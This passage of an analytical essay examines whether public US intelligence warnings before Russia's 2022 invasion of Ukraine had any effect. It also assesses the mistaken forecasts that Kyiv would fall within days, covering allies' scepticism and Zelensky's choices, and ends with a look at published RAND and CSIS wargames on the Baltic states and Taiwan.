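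Riemer finds this unconvincing. If Putin was bluffing, American officials were helping him by telling the world that his threat was real, and he could have used that threat to bargain. If he had already decided to invade, embarrassment was unlikely to stop him or to be his reason for going ahead. Putin could also have backed down easily, because Russia had denied all along that it intended to attack. Not invading would have made him appear truthful and the Americans look foolish. On 16 February, the day of the predicted order, nothing happened. Russia had dismissed the warnings as hysteria and was announcing that its troops were leaving, so Putin could have stopped there and claimed a victory over Western intelligence.

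The timing also counts against the charge. CIA analysts later judged that Putin most likely decided to invade in the first half of 2020, and the Americans found detailed signs of a plan to take Kyiv in the autumn of 2021, before they published anything. They never established exactly when he decided, so he may still have been open to persuasion that winter, but his aims predated the published warnings.

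Publication might also have had an effect by informing other people in the Kremlin, very few of whom knew of the plan. According to the Taipei Times, Putin kept it from his foreign minister, his spokesman and Dmitry Kozak, the deputy chief of staff who handled Ukraine. Kozak fully grasped that an invasion was coming only on 21 February, when he told Putin that it would be a disaster. The Washington Post had published an outline of the plan eleven weeks earlier, but Kozak apparently thought the American warnings were absurd. Officials who trust their own access to the president have little reason to believe what a foreign government says about his intentions.

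### Staged pretexts

A prebuttal exposes an expected false claim or staged pretext before the adversary can use it. American officials had expected Russia to stage "false flag" attacks, which it would carry out itself and blame on Ukraine. A prebuttal can be useful whether or not its forecast comes true. Once officials had warned of a fake atrocity video, Russia could either drop the video and lose a pretext for war, or release it to viewers who would already be looking for actors.

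Russia did not release the elaborate video that Price had described. According to Riemer, exposure apparently led Russia to cancel or change its covert operations. Huminski thinks it may have prevented some provocations. Both are right to be cautious, because Price had presented the video as something Russia was considering, and planners discard ideas for many reasons. The alleged plan for a puppet government is even weaker evidence that exposure worked, because the Russian army never took Kyiv and so had no opportunity to install one.

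Other provocations went ahead. In the week before the invasion, Russia blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas, the eastern region partly controlled by Russian-backed separatists, and British officials suspected a false flag when shells hit a kindergarten. Russian officials also claimed that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive incident and accused it of genocide. Huminski points out that the argument that prevention succeeded assumes that Russia needed a pretext and that the West was its main audience. Putin invaded even though few people in the West believed his pretexts, which suggests that he didn't need them to.

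The prebuttals probably did more to make Russia's stories less believable abroad, though the intelligence agencies share the credit with independent analysts. These analysts quickly debunked the forged evidence using public photographs and videos, and Dylan and Maguire think the analysts needed little help from governments. The disclosures may have made them and journalists more alert.

Publishing Russia's plans also gave Russian officials a reason to distrust one another, since a person or a system was clearly leaking them. American intelligence reportedly intercepted communications from Russian officers who were disturbed to see their plans in public. This evidence comes from the government that was running the campaign, and it shows that the officers were annoyed more clearly than it shows any change of plan. Jones argues that the search for leaks used up time and staff, which is likely,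 but Russia still invaded on several fronts with well over 100,000 troops.

### Whether publication changed the date

On 10 February American intelligence agencies told the White House to expect an attack around 16 or 17 February. They later found that Putin had ordered it for about 22 February, and it began on the 24th. Blinken was convinced that the Americans had delayed the invasion by calling Putin out publicly, and Jones also concludes that disclosure delayed it.

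Jones bases this mostly on the work of John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Showing an opponent that its next move is known can create doubt and slow its cycle. The theory explains how publication could have caused a delay, but proving that it did would require a Russian order postponing the attack, or testimony from someone in the small group that planned it, and Jones cites neither.

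The gap between the forecast and the attack could have other explanations. Western officials told journalists that China had asked Russia not to invade before the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, and the attack came four days later. Putin and his advisers were also still working out when their forces would be ready. American analysts may simply have made a mistake. Riemer thinks disclosure gave Ukraine some time but acknowledges that it may have hastened the invasion, because a leader who has lost strategic surprise gains little by waiting.

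Even if Putin did move the date because of the warnings, he gave up very little. Delaying by a week let him prove the most specific forecast wrong and still invade. The less specific forecasts, from December and from Budanov in November, were right because they allowed weeks or months for the attack.

Jones describes how the administration first named a day for the invasion, then gave a range of days, then stopped giving dates, and says that these changes led to concerns about crying wolf. Officials had reason to give embassies, airlines and the Ukrainian army even an uncertain date. Giving the public a single day was riskier, because when it passed without an invasion, people could easily decide that the whole forecast had been wrong.

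### Allies who planned for a war they did not expect

In mid-November Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, presented the forecast to NATO allies in Brussels. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with it, but France and Germany did not. Some of the intelligence chiefs present dismissed the idea of an invasion outright, while others feared that a strong response would provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

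Iraq was one reason for the disbelief. In 2003 the United States and Britain had justified an invasion with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. A European foreign minister who had believed the Americans then recalled telling Blinken so, and saying, "I'm old enough to remember 2003." The Americans added to the doubt by again hiding where their most sensitive information came from, and the minister complained that allies had to take their word for it.

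But many allies had a better reason to doubt the warning, because the plan looked likely to fail. Even if only 10 percent of Ukrainians resisted, that would be 4 million people, and Russia had far too few soldiers at the border to control them. Polish intelligence, which had no history of trusting Moscow, knew the Russian troops in Belarus well. They were mostly new recruits without enough fuel or ammunition, so the Poles took them for a distraction from a smaller attack in the Donbas. The sceptics were largely right that Russia could not easily take Kyiv and install a government, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew this too. Handel's risk paradox applies here, as it did to the Hamas attack of 2023, because a reckless operation is hard to predict when observers expect the attacker to be sensible.

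Publishing more satellite pictures did not settle the argument, because independent experts could confirm the troop build-up, which nobody disputed, but the claims about Putin's intentions depended on secret sources. The French ambassador in Kyiv, Étienne de Poncins, said that France had the same information about the troops and disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". Huw Dylan, co-author of the 2022 study, also said in the Taipei Times reconstruction that analysts usually find scepticism safer, because they have more to answer for if they wrongly predict something enormous.

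After about a month of American briefings, governments that doubted Russia would invade agreed to start planning in case it did. Allies could therefore prepare sanctions and military reinforcements without agreeing on whether the forecast was right. In early February Biden sent about 2,000 troops to Germany and Poland and moved another 1,000 from Germany to Romania. Several countries agreed on sanctions in the last days before the invasion, and within two days after it began allies were sending more weapons to Ukraine.

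Dylan and Maguire think that publication put pressure on governments that might have ignored a private warning, because legislators and journalists could now ask what they were doing about it. In December, Olaf Scholz, the new German chancellor, sought a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February, perhaps because of the forecast, he was warning of serious consequences and calling Russia's claims of genocide ridiculous. But he still would not send weapons to Ukraine or publicly threaten to cancel Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia. He changed those policies only after Putin had recognised two separatist regions as independent states on 21 February and then invaded.

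Some allies remained unconvinced until the invasion began. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, flew into Kyiv on the evening of 23 February and refused a place in the diplomatic convoy that left that night. Polish intelligence officers had to help him leave the next day. The head of French military intelligence, Eric Vidaud, later lost his job, reportedly in part because his service had failed to foresee the invasion.

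NATO countries would probably have reacted strongly in 2022 even without a warning, because Russia sent armoured columns towards a European capital. Their preparations most plausibly made the response faster, because officials already had drafts of the sanctions and plans for moving troops. Those who credit disclosure with Western unity often compare 2022 with 2014, when allies had less information and responded slowly and weakly. The comparison is imperfect because in Crimea Russia used soldiers it could pretend were not its own. Huminski thinks the disclosure campaign worked much less well outside the West, where China and India kept up their relations with Moscow.

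### Zelensky's decision not to sound the alarm

Ukraine's government had the most reason to act on the forecast, but it played it down. Blinken briefed Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, in Glasgow at the start of November. Later that month the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told him that the invasion was a matter of "when", not "if". On 12 January Burns came to Kyiv and described a Russian plan to land troops at Hostomel, an airport just outside the city. A week later Zelensky released a video asking Ukrainians to stay calm and not to rush out to buy food and matches. He said they would be grilling meat as usual in the summer.

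In an August 2022 interview with the Washington Post, Zelensky said that if he had told people to expect war, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month from the previous October, and Russia would have conquered it in three days once it attacked. He had made a similar argument before the invasion. He feared that panic would wreck the economy and bring down the government even if Russia never invaded, and he suspected that Putin wanted this. He also thought that a general mobilisation might let Putin claim that Ukraine was preparing to attack.

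If Zelensky's figure of $7 billion a month meant lost output, he was predicting that an alarm would cut Ukraine's output by two-fifths, since the country produced about $200 billion in 2021, or some $17 billion a month. If he meant money leaving the country, the figure is easier to believe for a month or two than for five. Either way, it would be difficult to separate the effect of his words from that of the troops and the American warnings, which investors could already see. Zelensky couldn't keep the forecast secret, even if he chose not to add to the alarm. By mid-February, embassies were leaving Kyiv and the United States had told its citizens to go.

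Zelensky's argument also conflates two questions, whether an invasion was coming and whether he should have said so if it was. In August 2022 he defended his silence as the right response to a real threat, but before the invasion he seems mostly not to have believed in the threat. In November 2021 he sent a senior official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to pressure Russia. In February border guards intercepted a message in which a Chechen commander in Belarus reported that his men would soon be in Kyiv, but a recording of it reportedly failed to convince Zelensky. On the night of 23 February his wife had not packed a suitcase. By then he had told two visiting presidents that they might not see him alive again, so he had probably begun to change his mind. French and German leaders, who were still telling him that diplomacy could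 work, had made it easier to doubt the Americans.

The interview drew angry replies from Ukrainians who thought he should have trusted them with the truth. People who knew war was likely could have stored food and medicine, moved children and elderly parents away from the border, or left. Many thousands of those who had heard his advice to stay calm were soon in combat zones or under Russian occupation. This criticism assumes that most people would have prepared sensibly. British experience in the 1930s gives that assumption some support, since officials expected mass panic and saw very little, but Britain had a detailed evacuation scheme ready and did not face a ground attack on London.

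Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the armed forces, wanted martial law in January, or in February at the latest, because without it he could not legally reposition large numbers of troops. He believes that the lack of preparation badly hurt Ukraine at the start of the war. On 22 February the defence minister supported him in the national security council, but the council chose a state of emergency, a weaker measure, and Ukraine imposed martial law only after the missile strikes began.

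Some officers had prepared without permission. In January a group in military intelligence rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash, calling it a month-long training exercise. They extended the exercise when the month ended without a war. Senior commanders held table-top exercises that included an attack on the capital. On 18 February a Western official spent three hours briefing Budanov on the plan to seize Hostomel, which helped with last-minute defences there. On the final evening Zaluzhnyi's generals laid mines off Odesa and moved some units to better positions. One of the generals said they could have faced trial if the invasion had not come.

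Most of these preparations followed from private briefings and Ukraine's own intelligence. Sullivan had decided to concentrate on the army and the intelligence services because he could not convince the president. Publication had a clearer effect on civilians, thousands of whom signed up for military training courses because of the war scare. Overall, the public forecast did little to prepare Ukraine, which also reduced any chance that the forecast would prevent the invasion. Visible Ukrainian defences might have made Putin doubt that he could win quickly, but Zelensky's policy was to avoid a visible mobilisation.

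In the Taipei Times reconstruction, a general in Ukrainian military intelligence says Zelensky's silence probably saved the country. If Zelensky had told everyone to prepare, the general says, millions would have fled and Ukraine would most likely have fallen. Millions did flee after 24 February, jamming the roads by the first day, and Ukraine held out. But by then its army was fighting and its president had visibly stayed in Kyiv. In January, the government would still have been trying to persuade people, and perhaps itself, that a war was coming and that they should stay for it. Zaluzhnyi's alternative, using those weeks to move the army into position, is at least as plausible. But it would have required martial law, which Zelensky could not have declared quietly.

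## The forecasts that Kyiv would fall within days

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, senior American officials warned members of Congress in six hours of closed meetings that a full-scale invasion could bring down the government in Kyiv within days and kill tens of thousands of people. Newspapers published their figures that weekend. The officials were right that Russia would attack but badly wrong about how the invasion would go. If allies sent fewer weapons because they expected Ukraine to lose, the forecast made that defeat more likely, even though it did not happen.

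### What officials told Congress

Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, led the briefings with Blinken, Haines and General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer. According to The New York Times' *Deaths of 25,000-50,000 civilians* (2022), they described five things Putin might do, from a coup against Zelensky to the conquest of the whole country. They did not think he had made a final decision, so their casualty figures forecast what would happen if he chose the largest invasion. It could kill 25,000 to 50,000 civilians, 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers, and drive 1 to 5 million people out of Ukraine.

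The newspapers got these figures from anonymous sources, and the published versions differ. A Washington Post story reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2022) gave a forecast of up to 50,000 civilians "killed or wounded" and the fall of the government within two days. But Political Wire's *U.S. Warns of Grim Toll If Putin Invades Ukraine* (2022) quotes the Post as predicting up to 50,000 civilian deaths, so the Post apparently changed its wording. If the figure included the wounded, and three people were wounded for each one killed, it meant up to 12,500 deaths.

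Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* cites congressional sources who said Milley told them an invasion could kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers. Both numbers fall within the ranges reported in the New York Times and may have been his best guesses.

None of these reports gives the probability that Kyiv would fall or the period over which the deaths would occur. Milley reportedly said the city "could" fall in 72 hours, but "could" applies to almost any outcome with a probability above zero. By May, Senator Angus King remembered officials telling Congress "explicitly" that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. King's version is specific enough to grade with a scoring rule once someone assigns it a probability, but Milley's is not.

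### How the figures compare with the war

On 8 March Burns, the CIA director, told Congress that Putin's plan had depended on taking Kyiv within two days. Michigan Public (2022) quotes him as saying that after nearly two weeks the Russians still had not encircled the city. They left the Kyiv region about a month later. Also on 8 March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 Russian soldiers had died, while Russia had admitted to 498 deaths. Axios' *U.S. estimates 2,000 to 4,000 Russian troops killed in Ukraine war* (2022) notes that the agencies had "low confidence" in the US estimate.

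The two governments' figures are of little use for the later war. Russia's defence ministry last gave a total in September 2022, of just under 6,000 dead, and Zelensky put Ukraine's losses at more than 46,000 in February 2025, according to PBS's *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives much higher estimates for both sides in *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026). The table uses the CSIS estimates for soldiers and United Nations counts for civilians and refugees.

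| | Forecast for a full invasion | First weeks | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Kyiv | Within 48 to 72 hours | Not encircled after 12 days | Still in Ukrainian hands |
| Russian soldiers killed | 3,000–10,000 | 2,000–4,000 in 12 days | 400,000–450,000 by June 2026 |
| Ukrainian soldiers killed | 5,000–25,000 | No reliable count | 125,000–150,000 by June 2026 |
| Civilians killed | 25,000–50,000, or fewer if this included the wounded | More than 1,000 verified in five weeks | More than 14,000 verified by late 2025 |
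| Refugees | 1–5 million | About 4 million in five weeks | Nearly 6 million abroad in late 2025 |

The forecast of Russian deaths given to Congress was at least 40 times too low, mainly because it assumed a short war. Berrier's estimate for the first twelve days works out at 170 to 330 deaths a day. The CSIS total works out at 250 to 285 a day over more than four years, so the average daily rate was about the same as in those first days. At Berrier's rate, the number of dead would have passed 10,000 after one or two months.

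The forecasters also wrongly expected Ukraine to lose more soldiers than Russia. Milley's figures work out to nearly four Ukrainian soldiers killed for every Russian, but by CSIS estimates about three Russians have died for every Ukrainian.

The civilian forecast looks too high compared with the United Nations count, but that count includes only verified deaths, and the UN has had little access to places such as Mariupol, where thousands more probably died. The refugee forecast was the most accurate. Officials had expected people to flee the chaos after the government fell, and roughly the predicted number fled even though the government survived.

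### Why analysts expected a quick defeat

Private experts had been even more confident than the officials. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, drew on 181 reports, articles and interviews, most of them from think tanks and major newspapers. It found that 10 to 20 analysts dominated the discussion and largely agreed with one another. One thought Russia could devastate the Ukrainian army in the east in 30 to 40 minutes. In November 2021 CSIS, which later published the study, ran a forecast that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours".

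Much of this confidence came from comparing the size of the two forces. Russia had 900,000 soldiers on active duty and Ukraine 209,000, and Russia had more than eleven times as many combat aircraft. But Russia could not send its whole army. One of the most detailed pre-war estimates put 150,000 to 175,000 troops near the border, of whom at most 100,000 would lead the attack. The Ukrainian army had about 150,000, not counting the air force and navy. The historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the study's foreword, points out that the Russians had too few soldiers for a front of some 1,000 kilometres, and that the forests and standing water around Kyiv kept their vehicles on the roads. The Russians greatly outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv at first, because Ukraine had expected the main attack in the Donbas, but they couldn't keep their columns supplied.

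Analysts also treated similar evidence about the two armies differently. They counted Russia's war in Syria as valuable experience, although Russia had fought there mainly from the air, with few ground troops. They gave Ukraine's army much less credit for eight years of fighting in the Donbas against the enemy Ukraine was about to face. They discussed Ukrainian corruption at length and seldom mentioned Russian corruption, except to say that reforms had dealt with it.

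Cohen and O'Brien attribute the mistaken forecasts partly to who the analysts were. Almost all were specialists on the Russian military, and major think tanks had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's point of view. Officers from Britain, Canada and the United States had spent years training Ukrainian soldiers, and some were among the few optimists. Strachan says that in Britain their reports went into a separate file, and that nobody used them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

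Many analysts then based their picture of the war on the American invasion of Iraq. The Economist wrote in January 2022 that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as the Americans had reached Baghdad in 2003. For that to happen, the Russian air force would have had to coordinate hundreds of strikes a day, as the American one had, and the Ukrainians would have had to resist no better than an Iraqi army weakened by years of sanctions. Forecasters had made a similar mistake before the 1991 Gulf War by counting Iraq's tanks and giving too little weight to its soldiers' morale.

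The pessimists were right about some things. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023) describes early Russian gains along every line of advance, and according to the later CSIS figures, Russia seized about 115,000 square kilometres in under five weeks. On the fifth day of the war, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 28, 2022* (Clark, Barros and Stepanenko, 2022) still judged that Ukraine probably could not stop Russia from encircling Kyiv if Russia committed enough troops.

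Some analysts have since argued that the forecasts were almost right. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport on the first morning of the invasion, and if they had held it that day, reinforcements might have flown in and reached the government quarter. The forecasts may have been slightly self-defeating, because the intelligence behind them included private warnings about Hostomel that helped the defenders.

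Cohen and O'Brien doubt that the warnings or the fight for the airport decided the outcome. A Russian column would still have had to enter a large city full of armed people, and a warning about Hostomel does not explain why Ukrainian units later counterattacked successfully around Kyiv and Kharkiv. They also reject the excuse that Putin and his intelligence advisers ruined a sound military plan, because the army itself was responsible for its poor logistics and exposed armoured columns.

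The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) responds to the study by arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. Cohen and O'Brien agree, and say the analysts should therefore have sounded less certain. But they quote many statements about what Russia "could" do and do not grade the forecasts as probabilities, so it is hard to tell how many analysts would have given Ukraine a one-in-four chance if asked.

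### Preparing for a Ukrainian defeat

Governments acted on the forecasts before Russia invaded. Embassies moved out of Kyiv, and the United States withdrew its remaining military trainers from Ukraine, about 300 troops, mostly from the Florida National Guard. American training had begun in 2015 and, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, stopped only a few weeks before the invasion. The forecast of an attack alone might have caused these departures, since Biden did not want American soldiers or diplomats caught in a war with Russia, but the expectation that Kyiv would fall made leaving more urgent.

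The reported American offer to evacuate Zelensky depended more directly on expecting defeat. If he had accepted, Russia would have largely succeeded in removing the government from the capital, which officials had predicted it would do in two days. Soldiers and mayors would have had to decide whether to keep fighting for a president who had left. He refused, but his decision alone could have made the forecast self-fulfilling.

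Officials also planned for what would follow a defeat, discussing a government in exile and a guerrilla war against the occupiers. Strachan criticises politicians who accepted this prospect calmly, as if Ukraine could lose the conventional war and then win the guerrilla war. An insurgency would have divided Ukrainians and bred crime and corruption, as insurgencies had in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some analysts opposed helping insurgents at all, because they expected terrible Russian reprisals and doubted that Ukrainians in the east would resist.

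The refugee forecast was more useful. By the February briefings, the United States was preparing for a refugee crisis and European governments were discussing where to house people. These plans could help refugees without making a Russian victory more likely.

### Whether pessimism kept weapons from Ukraine

Cohen and O'Brien argue that low expectations restricted military aid before the invasion and made allies hesitate afterwards. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ukraine has a 30 percent chance of holding Kyiv without more weapons and a 60 percent chance with them, and that allies will send them only if experts put its chances above one-half. A published forecast of 30 percent would then be correct because no weapons would arrive, and one of 60 percent would be correct because they would. Experts who published the lower figure would look accurate,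 but they would have denied Ukraine the better chance.

Several analysts argued publicly that military aid would do little to help Ukraine in a conventional war. In January 2022 an essay in Foreign Policy, also published by the research organisation RAND, said the military balance was so lopsided that any American help in the coming weeks would be "largely irrelevant". A witness told a British parliamentary committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight even with very capable weapons, and that Britain should look at equipping it to fight unconventionally. Such advice affects which weapons governments send as well as how many. Guerrillas can use shoulder-fired missiles, but aircraft and large air-defence systems are useful only to a state that expects to keep its bases.

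The Foreign Policy essay also noted that Ukraine could not have received complex weapons and learned to use them in a month, so an optimistic forecast in January 2022 would have come too late to change much. Pessimistic forecasts from earlier years had more time to do harm. In 2017, when Washington was debating whether to send Ukraine anti-tank missiles, a writer in the New York Times opposed the idea partly on the grounds that Russia's military superiority was well established.

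But officials gave members of Congress another reason for holding back. At the February briefings, several members complained that the administration had been slow to send anti-aircraft weapons and rocket launchers. Officials replied that a large supply of arms could give Russia a reason to invade, Fox News reported. After the invasion, they worried about a wider war. Berrier's analysts concluded in studies that giving Ukraine fighter jets would lead to one, according to The Washington Times (2022).

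The increase in aid after the invasion does not settle which reason mattered more, because both had weakened. The United States had allocated $200 million in December 2021, and the Wilson Center puts US military aid since February 2022 at about $47 billion. Ukraine had shown that it could fight, so pessimism about its chances was a weaker reason to withhold aid. Russia had also invaded, so aid could no longer provoke an invasion.

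By April 2022 few people thought Ukraine was about to collapse, yet Western governments waited many more months before sending modern tanks, long-range missiles and jets. Fear of escalation can explain that delay, but the expectation of a quick defeat cannot. Doubts about how much aid Ukraine could absorb may also have contributed. In May 2022 Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that this was very hard to judge because American intelligence probably had more insight into the Russian side. She then said that the United States did not want to end up in World War III.

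Governments that expected an attack had a reason to send Ukraine weapons quickly, but those that also expected Kyiv to fall in three days had a reason not to send anything Russia might capture. Britain had much the same intelligence as the United States and still sent thousands of anti-tank missiles in January, so the forecast of defeat did not dictate policy.

In The Daily Beast's *This Is How the U.S. Totally Misjudged the War in Ukraine*, Rawlings, whose nonprofit sends drones to Ukraine, doubts that a better forecast would have changed American policy, saying that the United States was never going to send soldiers to defend the country. He is probably right about soldiers, but he also complains of a bad forecast that limited aid: American intelligence underestimated how important drones would be and so left Ukraine short of them.

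Pessimism probably reduced the weapons Ukraine had when the war began and affected decisions in its first days, but fear of provoking Russia better explains the restraint that followed. Cohen and O'Brien offer little evidence from inside governments, such as a minister refusing a particular weapon because Ukraine would lose. Ukraine held Kyiv mostly with upgraded Soviet equipment, so if the forecasts did reduce its chances, the effect was too small to cause the defeat they predicted.

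### Western forecasts and Russian expectations

The briefings reached Moscow at once. Dmitry Polyanskiy, a Russian diplomat at the United Nations, called the American assessment "madness" and "scaremongering", according to The Week's *The idea that Russia will seize Kyiv*. The figures were a poor deterrent. American officials wanted Putin to see the risks of a war, but their published estimate was that he could take Kyiv in days and lose fewer soldiers than the Soviet Union had lost in Afghanistan.

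There is little sign that Putin needed Western experts' forecasts to be confident that his army could win. In October 2021, before most of the forecasts appeared, American officials concluded that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Putin also thought of Ukrainians and Russians as one people and expected little resistance. Russian units crossed the border with supplies for only a few days, and some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

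The influence probably ran mainly from Russian planning to Western forecasts. The 72 hours in Milley's briefing match the Russians' estimate, and American analysts may have adopted it because they knew the Russian plan so well. Cohen and O'Brien think that Western claims about the quality of Russian forces also came largely from Russian sources. Georgetown University (2024) says that Russian and Western analysts shared the belief in a quick victory. When two groups draw on the same material, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, though a Russian general could easily have taken it as confirmation.

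More accurate forecasts were also public, and Putin ignored them. A group of Ukrainian military experts argued on 24 January that Russia could not capture most or all of the country. Nordot recalls that many others thought the force on the border was too small to take Kyiv or Kharkiv without massive losses. A similar judgement from the Pentagon would have carried more weight, but Putin might have dismissed it as an attempt to frighten him.

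### How the right forecast supported the wrong one

The sceptics who thought the Russian force too weak had mostly ruled out an invasion for that reason, while the Americans who expected one mostly thought it would succeed. Both views were coherent, but the sceptics were wrong about whether Russia would invade and the Americans were wrong about the result. It was hard to believe that Russia would soon launch an attack that was likely to fail, so the mistaken forecast of a quick victory probably made the correct forecast of an invasion more convincing.

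The invasion on 24 February discredited people who had doubted the American warnings. Officials deciding that morning whether to send missiles or evacuate an ambassador had just learned that the Americans had been right for months. It was natural to trust the American forecast for the next three days as well, and to discount people who had called the Russian army too small.

Predicting that Russia would attack required different knowledge from predicting that Kyiv would fall within days. To predict the attack, intelligence agencies needed to find out what Putin intended, and they had intercepted messages, satellite pictures and apparently sources close to the planning. An intercepted plan to take Kyiv in two days is excellent evidence of Russia's intentions but almost no evidence of its ability to carry them out. To predict the result, the agencies needed to know how well both armies would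 fight, and they had studied the Ukrainian army much less. The result also depended on decisions that had not yet been made, such as Zelensky's decision to stay.

Berrier had admitted in March that he had misjudged Ukraine's resistance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told senators in May that his agency had assessed Ukraine's "capacity to fight" and not its will, and that there had been more successes than failures. When King asked how anyone could call the three-day forecast accurate, Berrier replied that the agencies had done "a great job" of predicting what the Russians would do.

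## Published wargames of the Baltic states and Taiwan

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make the decisions of the opposing sides under set rules. In games that the research organisation RAND described in 2016, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 60 hours. In games that CSIS published in 2023, China usually failed to conquer Taiwan, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers. Neither organisation claimed that these wars would happen, but many readers took the results as predictions. This was partly understandable, because both reports advised governments on what to buy to avoid a disaster.

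### What a wargame can establish

A wargame starts after one side has decided to attack, so it can't show how likely the attack is. Its result is a conditional forecast, for example that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan will probably fail if the United States fights and Japan lets American aircraft use US bases in Japan. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) warn in *The First Battle of the Next War*, the CSIS report on Taiwan, that modelling an invasion does not make it inevitable "or even probable".

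They also warn against using a game designed for one purpose to serve another. Some games are experiments on decision-making. Erik Lin-Greenberg, for instance, ran games in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, to see how the loss affected the risk of escalation. Other games train officers, and their designers may make the enemy unrealistically strong to prevent complacency. Classified Pentagon games on Taiwan reportedly go badly for the United States. The CSIS team suggests this is partly because many wargames cover only the first days of a war, before reinforcements arrive.

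To analyse an invasion of Taiwan, CSIS used written rules where other games rely on an umpire's opinion. The rules give a ship's interceptor a 70 percent chance of destroying an incoming missile. If the ship fires two interceptors, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair stops 91 percent of missiles. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 percent. CSIS therefore ran some games in which a quarter of the missiles got through. Nobody knows which figure is right for a modern destroyer, but comparing the games shows that weak ship defences hurt China more, because it has more ships exposed.

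### RAND's games on the Baltic states

RAND ran its games between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015, after Russia had seized Crimea. The players were RAND analysts and people from the American armed services, the Joint Staff and a NATO command. Shlapak and Johnson write in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* that the players moved battalions and air squadrons across a map divided into hexagons ten kilometres wide. Tables based partly on Lanchester's equations, which forecasters also used before the Gulf War, determined the outcomes of combat.

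The scenario gave NATO about a week's warning, long enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up tanks. By the report's count, 12 NATO battalions faced 22 Russian ones, and seven of the 12 were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units. The Russian players usually advanced on Riga, the Latvian capital, while a smaller force secured the mainly Russian-speaking northeast of Estonia and went on towards Tallinn. Russian forces destroyed most of the NATO infantry before it could retreat. NATO aircraft inflicted heavy losses, but the aircraft ran out of time because NATO lacked strong ground forces to slow the Russians. In every game the Russians reached or entered at least one of the two capitals in 36 to 60 hours.

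NATO would then have had to choose between a bloody counteroffensive, a nuclear threat and accepting the loss. Further games suggested that six or seven brigades, including at least three with heavy armour, could prevent the quick defeat if they were in place when the fighting began. The report estimated that three new American armoured brigades would cost up to $13 billion to equip and about $2.7 billion a year to run. It left open whether even this force would deter a Russian government inclined to attack.

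An army that reaches a capital may still fail to capture it. The RAND report notes that good infantry can hold out in a city, at a terrible cost to the residents. Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv within days in 2022 but never took the city. That does not show that RAND was wrong, because the forces defending Riga and Tallinn in the games were far smaller than Ukraine's army.

### Whether RAND changed NATO's plans

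At a summit in Warsaw in July 2016, NATO leaders agreed to send a multinational battlegroup of about 1,000 soldiers to each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The decision came five months after RAND's report, but governments were already planning to reinforce the region when the report appeared. In early February, as it was reaching the press, the Obama administration announced plans to quadruple its special fund for reinforcing Europe to $3.4 billion. NATO defence ministers agreed in principle on a larger presence in the east the following week. Budgets of that size take months to prepare, so the report's publication cannot have caused the American request.

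The games might have influenced military planning before the report appeared. The players included staff from the American army and air force in Europe, who saw NATO lose in the games and went back to their jobs about a year before publication. But they already knew that Russia had taken Crimea and that NATO had no tanks in the Baltic states, so they may have reached the same conclusions without the games. To show that the games mattered, a historian would need a planning document that cites them or an official who changed their mind after playing.

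The size of the deployment suggests that NATO did not adopt RAND's reasoning. RAND recommended about seven brigades, and the three battlegroups in the Baltic states together made up roughly one. They could not have held Riga and Tallinn, but a Russian attack would have killed British, Canadian and German soldiers, which would have made it hard for their governments to stay out of the war. In September 2016, two months after the summit, RAND's video *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) again presented the case for several armoured brigades. RAND's report probably still helped those who were arguing for more troops.

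Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, criticised the report that spring on the website War on the Rocks, and the RAND team replied in June with *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016). A common objection to such games is that they assume an unlikely war, since Russia would risk fighting a nuclear-armed alliance for little gain. Preparing for an unlikely attack can be sensible, as insuring a house against fire can be, but how much to spend depends on how unlikely the attack is. Shlapak and Johnson compare the brigades' cost of $2.7 billion a year with the cost of a devastating war. A fairer comparison would multiply the cost of the war by how much the brigades would reduce its probability, which the games could not estimate.

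The report might also have publicized NATO's weakness. It stated that the alliance "cannot successfully defend" its most exposed members, and press coverage spread the finding. Small Wars Journal (2016) passed on a news story that called it a "sobering conclusion". Russian officers probably learned little about the military balance, since they could count battalions for themselves and RAND had used unclassified sources. They may have learned more about how pessimistic the Americans were. Russia has not invaded the Baltic states since, but this isn't evidence of the report's effect if Russia never intended to invade.

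### The CSIS games on Taiwan

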